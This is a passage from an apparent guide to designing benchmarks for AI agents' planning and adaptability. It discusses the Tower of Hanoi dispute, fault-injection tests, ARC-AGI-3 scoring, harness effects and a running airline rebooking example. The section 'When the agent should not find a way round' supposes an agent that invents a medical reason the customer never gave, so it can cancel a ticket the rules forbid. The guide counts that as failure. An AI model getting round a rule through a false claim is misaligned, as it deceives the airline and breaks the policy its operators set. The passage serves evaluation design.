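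Plans can also be scored by comparing meanings instead of positions. Lassiter and Bent list a "Goal Alignment" test, credited to Meshkov (2026), that turns the original task and the agent's final plan into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. The plan passes if the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

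A crude embedding that only counts words gives "cancel the booking" and "do not cancel the booking" a similarity of 3/√(3 × 5) = 0.77, just under the threshold. But requests are usually longer. Putting "do not" in front of "cancel the basic economy booking that the customer made three days ago" gives a similarity of 0.94, so the opposite instruction passes. Learned embeddings account for meaning better and would give different figures, so evaluators should test such pairs on the embedding they intend to use.

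A better embedding wouldn't fix the test, though. The customer asks the agent to cancel, and the correct plan is not to. The correct plan fails if the embedding separates the two sentences well, and both plans pass if it doesn't. A plan that repeats the request gets a perfect score of 1 either way.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Puzzles avoid some of these problems because a program can check every move. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used four puzzles to test "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They reported that accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. The debate that followed was largely about whether their score measured planning.

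In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The model had to write out the complete list of moves. A simulator then carried them out, checking that each move named a real peg, took a disk from a peg that had one, took the top disk, and didn't put it on a smaller disk. A single bad move failed the whole answer. The score depended only on valid moves and the right result, so a solution that was longer than necessary still passed.

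Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although most had plenty of room to write more.

Adding disks makes the puzzle bigger, but it also makes the answer longer. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, because the player has to move the N − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top. The table below uses the estimate in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) that each move takes about 10 tokens (the word fragments in which models write). The last column assumes a model that gets 99.9% of its moves right.

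| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically none |

Shojaee and colleagues allowed the main models 64,000 tokens. A list of moves for 15 disks is five times too long, so no model could have passed, however well it planned. With fewer disks the list fits, but a small chance of error on each move still adds up. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of a perfect list. A graph of the last column would show a steep collapse between eight and twelve disks, even though the model never got worse at choosing a move.

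Lawsen argued that the models knew the solution and were cutting their answers short. He quoted one that wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". He also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. He acknowledged that he had run too few trials for a firm result. He said that the model Claude Opus did most of the writing, and he corrected an early version that had overestimated how much text the puzzle required.

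Shojaee and colleagues replied, in a revised version of their paper, that the models had gone wrong long before they ran out of room. With eight disks, the first bad move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. They removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also switched off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and the model still failed at eight disks. They compared asking for a program to letting a student use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student can work it out.

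For the sizes that remain, Shojaee and colleagues have the stronger argument about the token limit. A model that only stopped early would produce a short list of correct moves, but these lists contained wrong ones. A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results either. If a model makes its first mistake around move 50, it gets about 2% of its moves wrong, and at that rate it should solve only about half of the five-disk puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them, so its error rate must have risen with the size of the puzzle. It also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it had got past move 100 with 10.

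But the difficulty of finding a plan didn't cause these failures. When Shojaee and colleagues gave models the standard algorithm for the puzzle, so that they only had to carry it out, the models still failed at about the same size. That format therefore scores execution. Lawsen's program format comes close to scoring recall, because it tests whether a model can state a famous procedure that it has probably seen many times.

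### The impossible river crossings

The second dispute was more clear-cut. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that held three people whenever there were more than three pairs. Lawsen pointed out that this puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs, so a model that correctly said it was unsolvable would have scored zero.

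Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases, explaining that the larger puzzles need a boat for four, which changes the problem. They added that most models were already failing with three pairs, where a solution exists and takes 11 moves. That is a fair defence of the smaller cases, but the zero scores for six or more pairs were not evidence of how well the models plan.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the puzzle with solvable cases only, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, and had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. These results aren't directly comparable with the original ones, which came from a different model, but the contrast between the two cases shows that the length of a solution is a poor guide to how much planning it takes. With a boat for four, one pair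 can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the rule never matters. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings and almost no foresight. Five pairs with a boat for three leave very few safe moves, and a wrong choice early on can ruin the attempt.

### What the replications added

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tried to remove the problem of output length from the Tower of Hanoi by asking for a few moves at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at about eight disks, so they concluded that output length wasn't the difficulty. Their test rules out a limit on the length of a single answer as the cause, but the model still had to get all 255 moves right, so small errors could add up as before. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards, often making legal moves back and forth without making progress.

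In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 solve the Tower of Hanoi one move per tool call, and showed them the new position each time. The models did worse than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They kept returning to earlier positions, and with eight disks they repeated the same move there about 40% of the time. These results count against the idea that the models failed mainly because they lost track of the disks, though each test was run only once. They also suggest that some of the success with complete lists came from reciting a familiar sequence.

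*A model of errors in transformers* (January 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of length. It always uses 10 disks and varies how many of the opening moves the model has to write. The disks' labels are shuffled so that the model can't rely on a memorised solution, and the prompt gives a rule for every move, in which the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number determines which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the model should move the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves got longer. The number of disks never changed and the model didn't have to find a plan, so the most likely cause is mistakes in carrying out the rule.

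These scores come from older models, but Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in newer ones, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. On nine kinds of puzzle, the models did well on easy versions, then fell off sharply beyond a level of difficulty that varied from puzzle to puzzle. Utsho and colleagues take a sudden drop as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect real reasoning to decline gradually. Their own formula for the chance of success undermines that inference. It raises the accuracy per move to the number of moves, which produces a sudden drop for any model that makes occasional mistakes.

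The surrounding software can also change the result completely. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER and tests it on the Tower of Hanoi, where 20 disks take just over a million moves. Completing the puzzle without errors shows that language models can be part of a system that reliably executes a very long plan, but not that any one of them could have thought of the plan.

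### Building a test that needs a planner

The evaluator should start by confirming that every case has a correct answer, ideally by running a scripted solution through the same scorer. Impossible cases can be useful if the scorer accepts "this can't be done" as a correct answer. For example, if Friday is full, the airline agent should leave the Thursday ticket unchanged and tell the customer.

The answer also has to fit within the model's length limit, which the evaluator can check before testing by working out the length of the longest correct answer. The evaluator can vary the planning required independently of the answer's length by changing the rules of the puzzle. Adding a fourth peg cuts the shortest solution for eight disks from 255 moves to 33, and knowing the three-peg solution doesn't help find the shorter one. The evaluator would need to cap the number of moves, because a model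 could otherwise ignore the extra peg and give the three-peg solution. *Lost in Context* (2026), which uses the puzzle to study how models behave under long contexts, already has a prompt that leaves the number of pegs open.

A scorer also needs to check every step. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle and then an illegal one. It wrote another 40 lines and ended by claiming that all the disks had reached their destination. A scorer that read only the last line would have marked the solution correct. How heavily to penalize a bad step depends on the task. In a written list of moves, everything after an illegal move is meaningless. If the airline's booking system rejects a mistyped date, the agent can type it again. But the system accepts cancellations that the airline's policy forbids, so the airline also has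 to check the agent's actions against the policy.

Finally, the test needs variations that an agent can't handle by habit. In the last of three versions of the Friday request, the customer can pay only with the credit from the Thursday ticket, so the agent has to check for a Friday seat, cancel the Thursday ticket and then buy the Friday one.

| Agent | Seats on Friday, pays by card | Friday full | Seats on Friday, pays with credit |
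| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cancels first | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Always buys first | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails, unless it recovers |
| Checks seats and payment, then chooses the order | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Each habit passes two of the three versions, so the airline should give credit only for passing all three, as with the paired requests. An agent that buys first might also recover when the system refuses the payment, but the airline should record that separately, as evidence of adaptability. Three versions won't rule out every habit, and agents may learn these versions if the airline keeps using them, so it will need to write new ones.

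The fourth clause of the definition is:

> *The airline credits the agent with planning only if it succeeds in every version of a request in which one changed fact calls for different steps or a different order. Before testing, the airline confirms that each version has a correct answer and that the agent has room to give it. It checks each action against the booking system and the policy. It gives no marks for a written plan and takes none off for harmless extra steps.*

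## Scoring adaptability

Adaptability is an agent's ability to deal well with something it did not foresee. In the rebooking task, for example, an agent that tries to buy the new ticket first may still recover when the system refuses the payment.

The person writing a test of adaptability has to think of a surprise, decide what a good response would be, and build a scorer for it. The surprise can therefore be unforeseen only by the agent and its developers, and it may not stay that way. Once a test is public, developers can train on it or on thousands of imitations. If scores then rise, it may be because agents have become more adaptable or because the test has become less surprising.

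Evaluators can test how an agent adapts by breaking something in a familiar kind of task or by putting the agent in a world with unfamiliar rules.

### Breaking something mid-task

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents find another way to complete a task when a tool stops working. The agent answers questions about databases by calling functions from a library of 4,450. The functions have names like `function_987`, so the agent must search the library and read the documentation to learn what they do.

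Each of the 830 questions has at least two solutions that share no functions. For example, one question asks for the ids and salaries of the employees who report to Shelley. The agent can answer it with a single function, or use one function to find Shelley's id and another to find the employees who report to that id. When the agent first tries a function that belongs to a correct solution, the benchmark disables that function and returns a message that it is unavailable, but always leaves another solution available.

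| Model | Correct without a fault | Correct with a fault | Share of accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 38.9% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 64.1% | 35.3% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 42.3% | 23.3% | 55% |

The last column is the better measure of adaptability, because accuracy with a fault also depends on how well the agent does when nothing goes wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest accuracy with a fault, and GPT-4o kept the largest share of its accuracy, but both leads are small enough to be due to chance. Larger versions of the same models were generally more accurate but no more resilient.

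Even the last column reflects more than adaptability. In more than half of each model's failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Wang and colleagues removed the search and gave Qwen 2.5 only the three functions relevant to the question, a fault made little difference. The model could change its plan when given the alternative, but often couldn't find it in a large library. Some questions were also ambiguous. With hints to clarify them, Qwen 2.5 lost 33% of its accuracy instead of 45%.

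Wang and colleagues also gave agents only irrelevant functions, so that no answer was possible. Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily, while Qwen 2.5 generally failed to identify the task as impossible.

These models are now old, and the study includes no full test of reasoning models, so its figures are a poor guide to current agents. But its design is still useful. The airline could disable the reservation look-up but keep the customer's account page, which shows the same booking date. Running the request with and without the fault would distinguish agents that can't find another source for the date from agents that can't apply the 24-hour rule.

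### When the agent should not find a way round

In *Hell or High Water*, every disabled function is an accident, so the agent is right to work around it. But an airline's agent may be blocked by a rule. Suppose the cancellation tool rejects the basic-economy ticket because more than 24 hours have passed. A persistent agent might try again with a medical reason that the customer never gave, a kind of adaptation the airline doesn't want.

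A test therefore needs to check whether the response suits the obstacle. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, propose a criterion along these lines. They define adaptive interaction as the capacity to revise strategy in response to feedback within a session. Agents that repeat themselves whatever happens don't qualify, and neither do agents that improve only through later training. The evaluator takes an ordinary task, injects syntax, capability and semantic errors into the tools' output, and checks whether the agent responds differently to different errors and revises its plan. At the airline, the errors might look like this:

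| Injected error | What the agent sees | Sensible response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax | The tool rejects "3 May" and asks for the date as numbers | Send the same request in the right format |
| Capability | The tool cannot open bookings made through a travel agency | Use another tool, or pass the customer to a colleague |
| Semantic | The tool returns a valid booking in another customer's name | Notice the mismatch and look again before acting |

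Upreti and colleagues suggest that the score could be the rate at which an agent follows a failed approach with a different one. On its own, this would give full marks to an agent that abandons its approach after every error, even when it only had to retype a date. It would also give credit for the invented medical reason. Upreti and colleagues leave the exact scoring rule to the benchmark's designer. The airline would do better to list the acceptable responses to each error and score against that list.

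Upreti and colleagues leave the empirical benchmark to future work, and the example scores in their paper are illustrative estimates. They predict, but have not tested, that agents with the same overall score can differ on criteria such as adaptability, and that these differences will predict how the agents fail in real use. They also acknowledge that agents may behave differently with injected errors than in deployment, and that designing the errors for each task takes a lot of work.

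Both methods use faults that somebody listed in advance. If developers train agents on thousands of broken tools, the agents will become more useful, but a message that a tool is unavailable will no longer be new to them.

### Putting the agent in an unknown world

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, follows his definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. It tests agents on 135 small games, each played on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. At each turn, the agent presses one of up to five keys, undoes its last move or selects a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so acting quickly gives no advantage. The agent is instructed to win, but it has to work out for itself what counts as winning and what the keys do.

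The designers want the games to test four abilities:

- **Exploration:** acting to get information that the game does not otherwise provide.
- **Modelling:** working out how the game behaves well enough to predict what will happen next.
- **Goal-setting:** identifying a state worth reaching without being told.
- **Planning and execution:** finding a route to that state and correcting course along the way.

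The score doesn't separate these abilities, because an agent fails the level whether it never works out the goal or works it out but can't reach it. Upreti and colleagues suggest adding their perturbations to the games to tell these failures apart.

To keep prior knowledge from helping, the designers excluded letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differ from one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

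Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, without instructions. The foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

### From actions to a score

The score is called relative human action efficiency (RHAE), and the calculation has six steps:

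1. Count the agent's actions, a, on each level it completes.
2. Find the human baseline, h. Rank the people who completed the level by the number of actions they took, and use the median person's count. If there are two people in the middle, use the slower one.
3. Calculate the level score, (h/a)², and reduce it to 115% if it is higher. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0.
4. Average the level scores, giving the first level a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on.
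5. Cap the game's score at the completed levels' share of the total weight.
6. Average over all games.

With a human baseline of 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores (20/40)² = 25%, and one that takes 25 scores 64%. Here is a five-level game in which the baseline is 20 actions on every level:

| Level | Share of weight | Agent's actions | Level score | Adds to game score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
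| 1 | 1/15 | 18 | 115% (123% before the cap) | 7.7% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 100% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 25 | 64% | 12.8% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | 25% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 5/15 | Not completed | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | | | | **40.5%** |

The four completed levels carry 10/15 of the weight, so this agent could not have scored more than 67%, however quickly it finished them.

The paper is inconsistent about the cap on level scores. The text gives a maximum of 115%, but the formula caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132%. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on the public games, applies the cap after squaring, as in the table. The difference can affect an agent that is faster than the baseline on some levels and slower on others, but not one that is slower on every level.

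RHAE is based on SPL, the path-length score for navigation. Unlike SPL, it allows for necessary exploration, because the people who set the baseline were also seeing the game for the first time.

Squaring the ratio is more debatable. The designers thought it too generous to give half marks to an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person. But squaring can change which agent scores higher. Suppose two levels count equally and each has a baseline of 20 actions. Agent A takes 20 actions on one and 80 on the other, while agent B takes 28 on both. A leads by 53% to 51% with squaring, but B leads by 71% to 62.5% without it. We can't tell from the human data which ranking is right, because that depends on how bad it is to be very slow occasionally.

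### Which human sets the standard

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post from September 2026, defines the baseline as the median action count among players who completed the level. This matches the paper's definition except when an even number of players finished it, which leaves two in the middle. Both definitions exclude everyone who failed the level, so a score of 100% means playing like a typical successful player. The post's summary is looser and compares the model with "the median tested human".

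When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, The Decoder reported that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. The maximum level score was 100%. In April, ARC Prize lowered the baseline to the median player and raised the cap to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the median keeps one unusually efficient or lucky person from setting the standard, and the higher cap keeps one poor level from dragging down an otherwise good game.

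The best launch score rose from 0.37% in the March version of the paper to 0.50% in the April version, and the leading model changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Claude Opus 4.6. Particle News reported the original scores as 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. The April version gives 0.40% for Gemini, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.50% for Claude.

The easier baseline probably explains much of the rise. If the second-best player needed 20 actions and the median player 28, switching to the median would multiply an agent's score by (28/20)² = 1.96, about enough to account for the rise in Opus 4.6's score. But an easier baseline can't lower the score of a run that has already taken place, so it doesn't explain why GPT-5.4's score fell. ARC Prize also released new versions of several games on the day it changed the baseline, which may be part of the explanation.

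None of this matters much for scores below 1%, but it could matter a great deal for a better agent. An agent that took 28 actions on that level would have gone from 51% to 100% without improving.

momom2, a commenter on an online forum, accused the designers of choosing a metric that guarantees high human scores, punishes anything slower, and hides anything better. There is something to this, since the baseline comes only from people who succeeded, on games that the foundation selected because people could solve them. But the metric did not create the gap at launch. The foundation stops an agent once it has taken five times the human baseline on a level, so any level it completes scores at least (1/5)² = 4%. An agent with an overall score of 0.50% can therefore have completed levels carrying at most an eighth of the total weight. Even without the squaring, it would have done badly.

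### What counts as a cost

RHAE counts only actions that affect the game. An agent loses no points for reasoning at length, using internal tools or discarding ideas. The designers recognise that data, time, computing power and risk are also resources, and they call it an "opinionated decision" to represent them all by the number of actions.

Counting actions makes it possible to compare people with machines, and an agent that tries every key at random will score badly. But an agent can also do its trial and error outside the game. Zeng and colleagues let agents write a program that imitates the game and search through it before making a move. In one level, the search examined 2,496 positions to find a 15-move plan, and none of them counted as an action. People also imagine moves before making them, but they don't examine thousands of positions.

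ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run next to the score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation keeps unpublished but uses to test commercial models. The run cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid human players $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. People therefore cost about $13 to $18 per attempt, and Astra cost roughly 19 to 37 times as much.

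The comparison is unfair to Astra in one way, because people often failed, so their cost per solved game was higher than their cost per attempt. ARC Prize points out that the fee mostly pays for a participant's time and willingness to take part. It estimates that the energy used by the player's brain would cost about 0.067 cents per game at electricity prices. Comparing that figure with the price of a commercial model is also unfair, since the model's price covers much more than electricity. It is easier to agree on what counts as one move than on how to compare these costs.

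More reasoning did not always cost more. In one harness, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting, while its medium setting scored only 38.6% and cost $48,090. An agent that understands a game probably finishes it in fewer turns, which lowers the cost.

### Whether the games are still new

The designers learned from the earlier ARC tests that keeping test tasks secret doesn't guarantee that they are new to a model. Those tests consist of puzzles on coloured grids, with each colour represented by a number. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that they gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a prompt that did not mention ARC or explain the colours, but the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. They concluded that its training data included a lot of ARC material.

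The private puzzles were similar to the public ones, so a developer could prepare a model for them without seeing them. The model could generate new puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened, but can't tell whether it was deliberate or how much it raised scores. The colour names are good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, which has been public since 2019, but not that it had seen the private puzzles.

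The foundation published only 25 ARC-AGI-3 games and deliberately made the private ones different and harder, but it can't inspect what companies train on. Zeng and colleagues list each model's score with the date its training data ended. Among models whose data ended before the games came out, the highest score on the semi-private set was 7.8%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, whose data ended later, scored 30.2% and 62.7%. These newer models may have scored higher because they trained on the public games, or simply because they are better.

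A test published after a model's training data ends can help separate these explanations. DiG-bench, a collection of 70 text games with hidden rules, came out in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 won 71.4% of the games, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at its highest reasoning setting. Going by the reported dates, neither Opus 5 nor Astra had trained on these games, so at least part of the improvement seems to carry over to other unknown worlds. Both models may still have trained on similar games.

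### What GPT-6 Astra did to the test

Before the launch, the designers expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. They thought that even an agent that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. But within six months, Astra, in its better harness and at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

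ARC Prize now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a leading model either doesn't understand a game or understands it and plays about as efficiently as a person. If this holds, counting actions will add little to counting completed levels when comparing the best models. Counting actions was still useful for Astra because it showed that the model wasn't winning by trying everything. Astra's notes also suggest this. It invented a shorthand for the state of each game, with entries for its position, which way it was facing and what it was carrying.

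The cap now hides differences among the top agents, as momom2 complained. An agent that takes half as many actions as humans on every level gets the same overall score as one that takes just as many, so ARC Prize had to report Astra's advantage separately.

ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. It describes the benchmark as tightly bounded in scope and format, with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and says the benchmark does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The benchmark has nothing like an airline's customers, who may change their minds or misremember the booking date, and who don't respond the same way every time.

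The airline can still borrow from the design. It could invent a fare policy that no real airline has, such as one allowing cancellation until 24 hours after the last seat change, and give it to the agent and to experienced staff at the same time. The staff's results would show whether the policy is clear enough to apply and how many questions a competent person needs to ask the customer. The airline should include staff who get it wrong, so that the standard doesn't come only from those who succeed. It should count questions to the customer and changes to records, but it needn't count look-ups, which do no harm. It can list computing costs in a separate column.

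The airline needs to invent a new policy for each round of testing. Once it has sent a policy to a vendor's model, the vendor may have a copy, so the policy may no longer be new to the agent.

The fifth clause of the definition is:

> *The airline tests adaptability by running the same request with and without a fault or an unfamiliar rule, and reports both results. Before testing, it writes down which responses suit each obstacle. Finding another permitted route counts as success, and so does saying that none exists, if that is true. Getting round a rule counts as failure. The airline keeps these tests private, replaces them after use, and reports the cost of each run separately from the score.*

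## Fixing the interface between agent and task

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same ARC-AGI-3 games, depending mainly on the harness, the software around the model. So an evaluator has to fix not only the task but also how the agent sees it (as text, a picture or a grid of numbers), how it acts (by clicking, writing code or calling tools), what it may remember and whom it talks to. Any of these can change the agent's results on the airline task without changing its ability to apply the 24-hour rule. Suppose the agent looks up the booking at the start, and the harness shows it only the last twenty messages. If the customer is still arguing at message thirty, the agent can no longer see the booking date. It passes if it looks up the date again and may fail if it guesses, so the score now depends partly on whether it notices that the date is missing.

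### What the agent may remember

ARC Prize designed its Standard harness to be minimal and the same for every company's models. It gives the model all the information needed to solve a game, but the model has to decide what to keep in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations by replacing older material with a shorter version.

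| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Difference in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
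| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. An evaluator testing whether reasoning helps Astra play these games would also reach different conclusions depending on the harness, because the reasoning setting changed the score by up to 45 points in one and by about 3 in the other.

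The bottom row shows that the Provider Adapter raised the score by 61.5 points even when the model was set to do no reasoning and so should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of the gain may therefore come from how the harness handles the conversation, but ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect that OpenAI had already found with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

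OpenAI changed two settings, keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of dropping old messages. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI reports one score for both changes, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells access to the features it recommends. But ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a large effect too.

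### A common harness or the usual one

The case for a common harness is that it keeps the developer's work out of the model's score. A company could build a maze solver into its own harness, and the model would get the credit. Even general tools can make a big difference. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and it wrote programs such as `maze_solver.py` and `patrol_solver.py`. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It also believes a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness and Sol scored 7.8%, which shows that a better model can overcome much of the handicap it imposes.

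The case for testing a model in its usual harness is that a test should predict how the model will behave when people use it. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and its products, ChatGPT and Codex, preserve that reasoning. A score obtained without it measures a system that few users of those products will encounter. Giving every model the same harness can also favour one over another, for example if one has had more practice at taking notes.

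*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this bias can be. Its 114 tasks require an agent to use both a desktop's graphical interface and its command line, for instance to spot a fault on a dashboard and then edit a configuration file. Two models were tested, each in its own developer's harness, the other developer's harness and the open-source OpenClaw.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
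| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, from Anthropic | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| Codex CLI, from OpenAI | 13.2% | 35.1% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |

All three rows are fair in the sense that both models use the same harness, but the winner changes from row to row. Even in OpenClaw, Claude leads by only two tasks. An evaluator who wants to compare models in general should therefore use several common harnesses, or at least not call one of them neutral.

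An airline that buys a finished service agent should test the whole product, including the vendor's harness. If it has built its own harness and only needs to choose a model, it should test each candidate model in that harness. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and defines the two harnesses in the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. Many reports on Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the comparison to 62.7% against 7.8%, both from the Standard harness, and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same mistake. The correction reduces the gap from about 92 points to about 55.

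The correction contains a similar mistake. TNW writes that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. But the 30.2% comes from the semi-private games, so the two results differ in the games used as well as the harness. A comparison table in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists Nvidia's result as self-reported and on the public games.

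### Numbers or pictures

A person playing ARC-AGI-3 sees a coloured picture, but a model may receive the same board as a 64 × 64 grid of numbers. Banwait argues that models fail at the games mainly because this format leads them to misperceive the board, not because they can't plan.

In the central experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of a maze game with four versions of the interface. The human baseline for the level is about 10 actions.

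| What the model received | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| The board as numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| A picture of the board | 12–24 |
| The picture and a description of its structure | 12 |
| The same, and the ability to run Python | 6 |

The first two rows are the most informative because the picture and the numbers contain the same information, whereas the last row changes how the model acts as well as what it sees. But Banwait ran each version only once, on one level, and it is unclear why a single run would produce a range such as 12 to 24.

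On a harder level of the same game, the model used up its actions on irrelevant objects when it had only screenshots. It finished in 6 actions when it also had a briefing that explained what each object did and how the game worked. Banwait concludes that the model could plan all along. That seems right for this level, but besides helping the model see, the briefing spared it from working out what the objects do, which is a large part of what the game is supposed to test.

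Banwait then wrote a program that produces briefings automatically. Each briefing separates measurements, such as "reachable in 6 steps", from guesses, such as which object the player controls, and suggests an action to test each guess. On the opening screens of two games, these briefings scored 25 out of 28 for conveying things like the goal and the player's position, compared with 3 for a plain text description. The grading wasn't blind, and both games had been used to develop the program. On 23 other games, the program identified the player's object in only 6 of the 14 games where the check applied.

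Two full runs on the public games weakly suggest that the briefings help. The agent scored 63.5% with them and 59.4% without, but it completed fewer levels with them (138 against 143). The runs also differed in other ways, and Banwait calls the comparison only suggestive. The agent had pictures in both runs, so the comparison doesn't show whether pictures work better than numbers.

OpenAI's experiment with Sol is evidence against the broader claim. OpenAI gave the model a text version of each board throughout, and the score still nearly tripled when the model could remember more. The maze suggests that perception can decide whether a model solves a level, but memory also affects the score.

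The airline may have a similar problem if its fare policy is a scanned document. An agent might misread a table in the scan and then correctly follow the wrong rule. The airline can check for this by giving the agent the same policy as plain text. If the agent now decides correctly, it needs a better copy of the policy rather than more practice applying rules.

### Clicking or writing code

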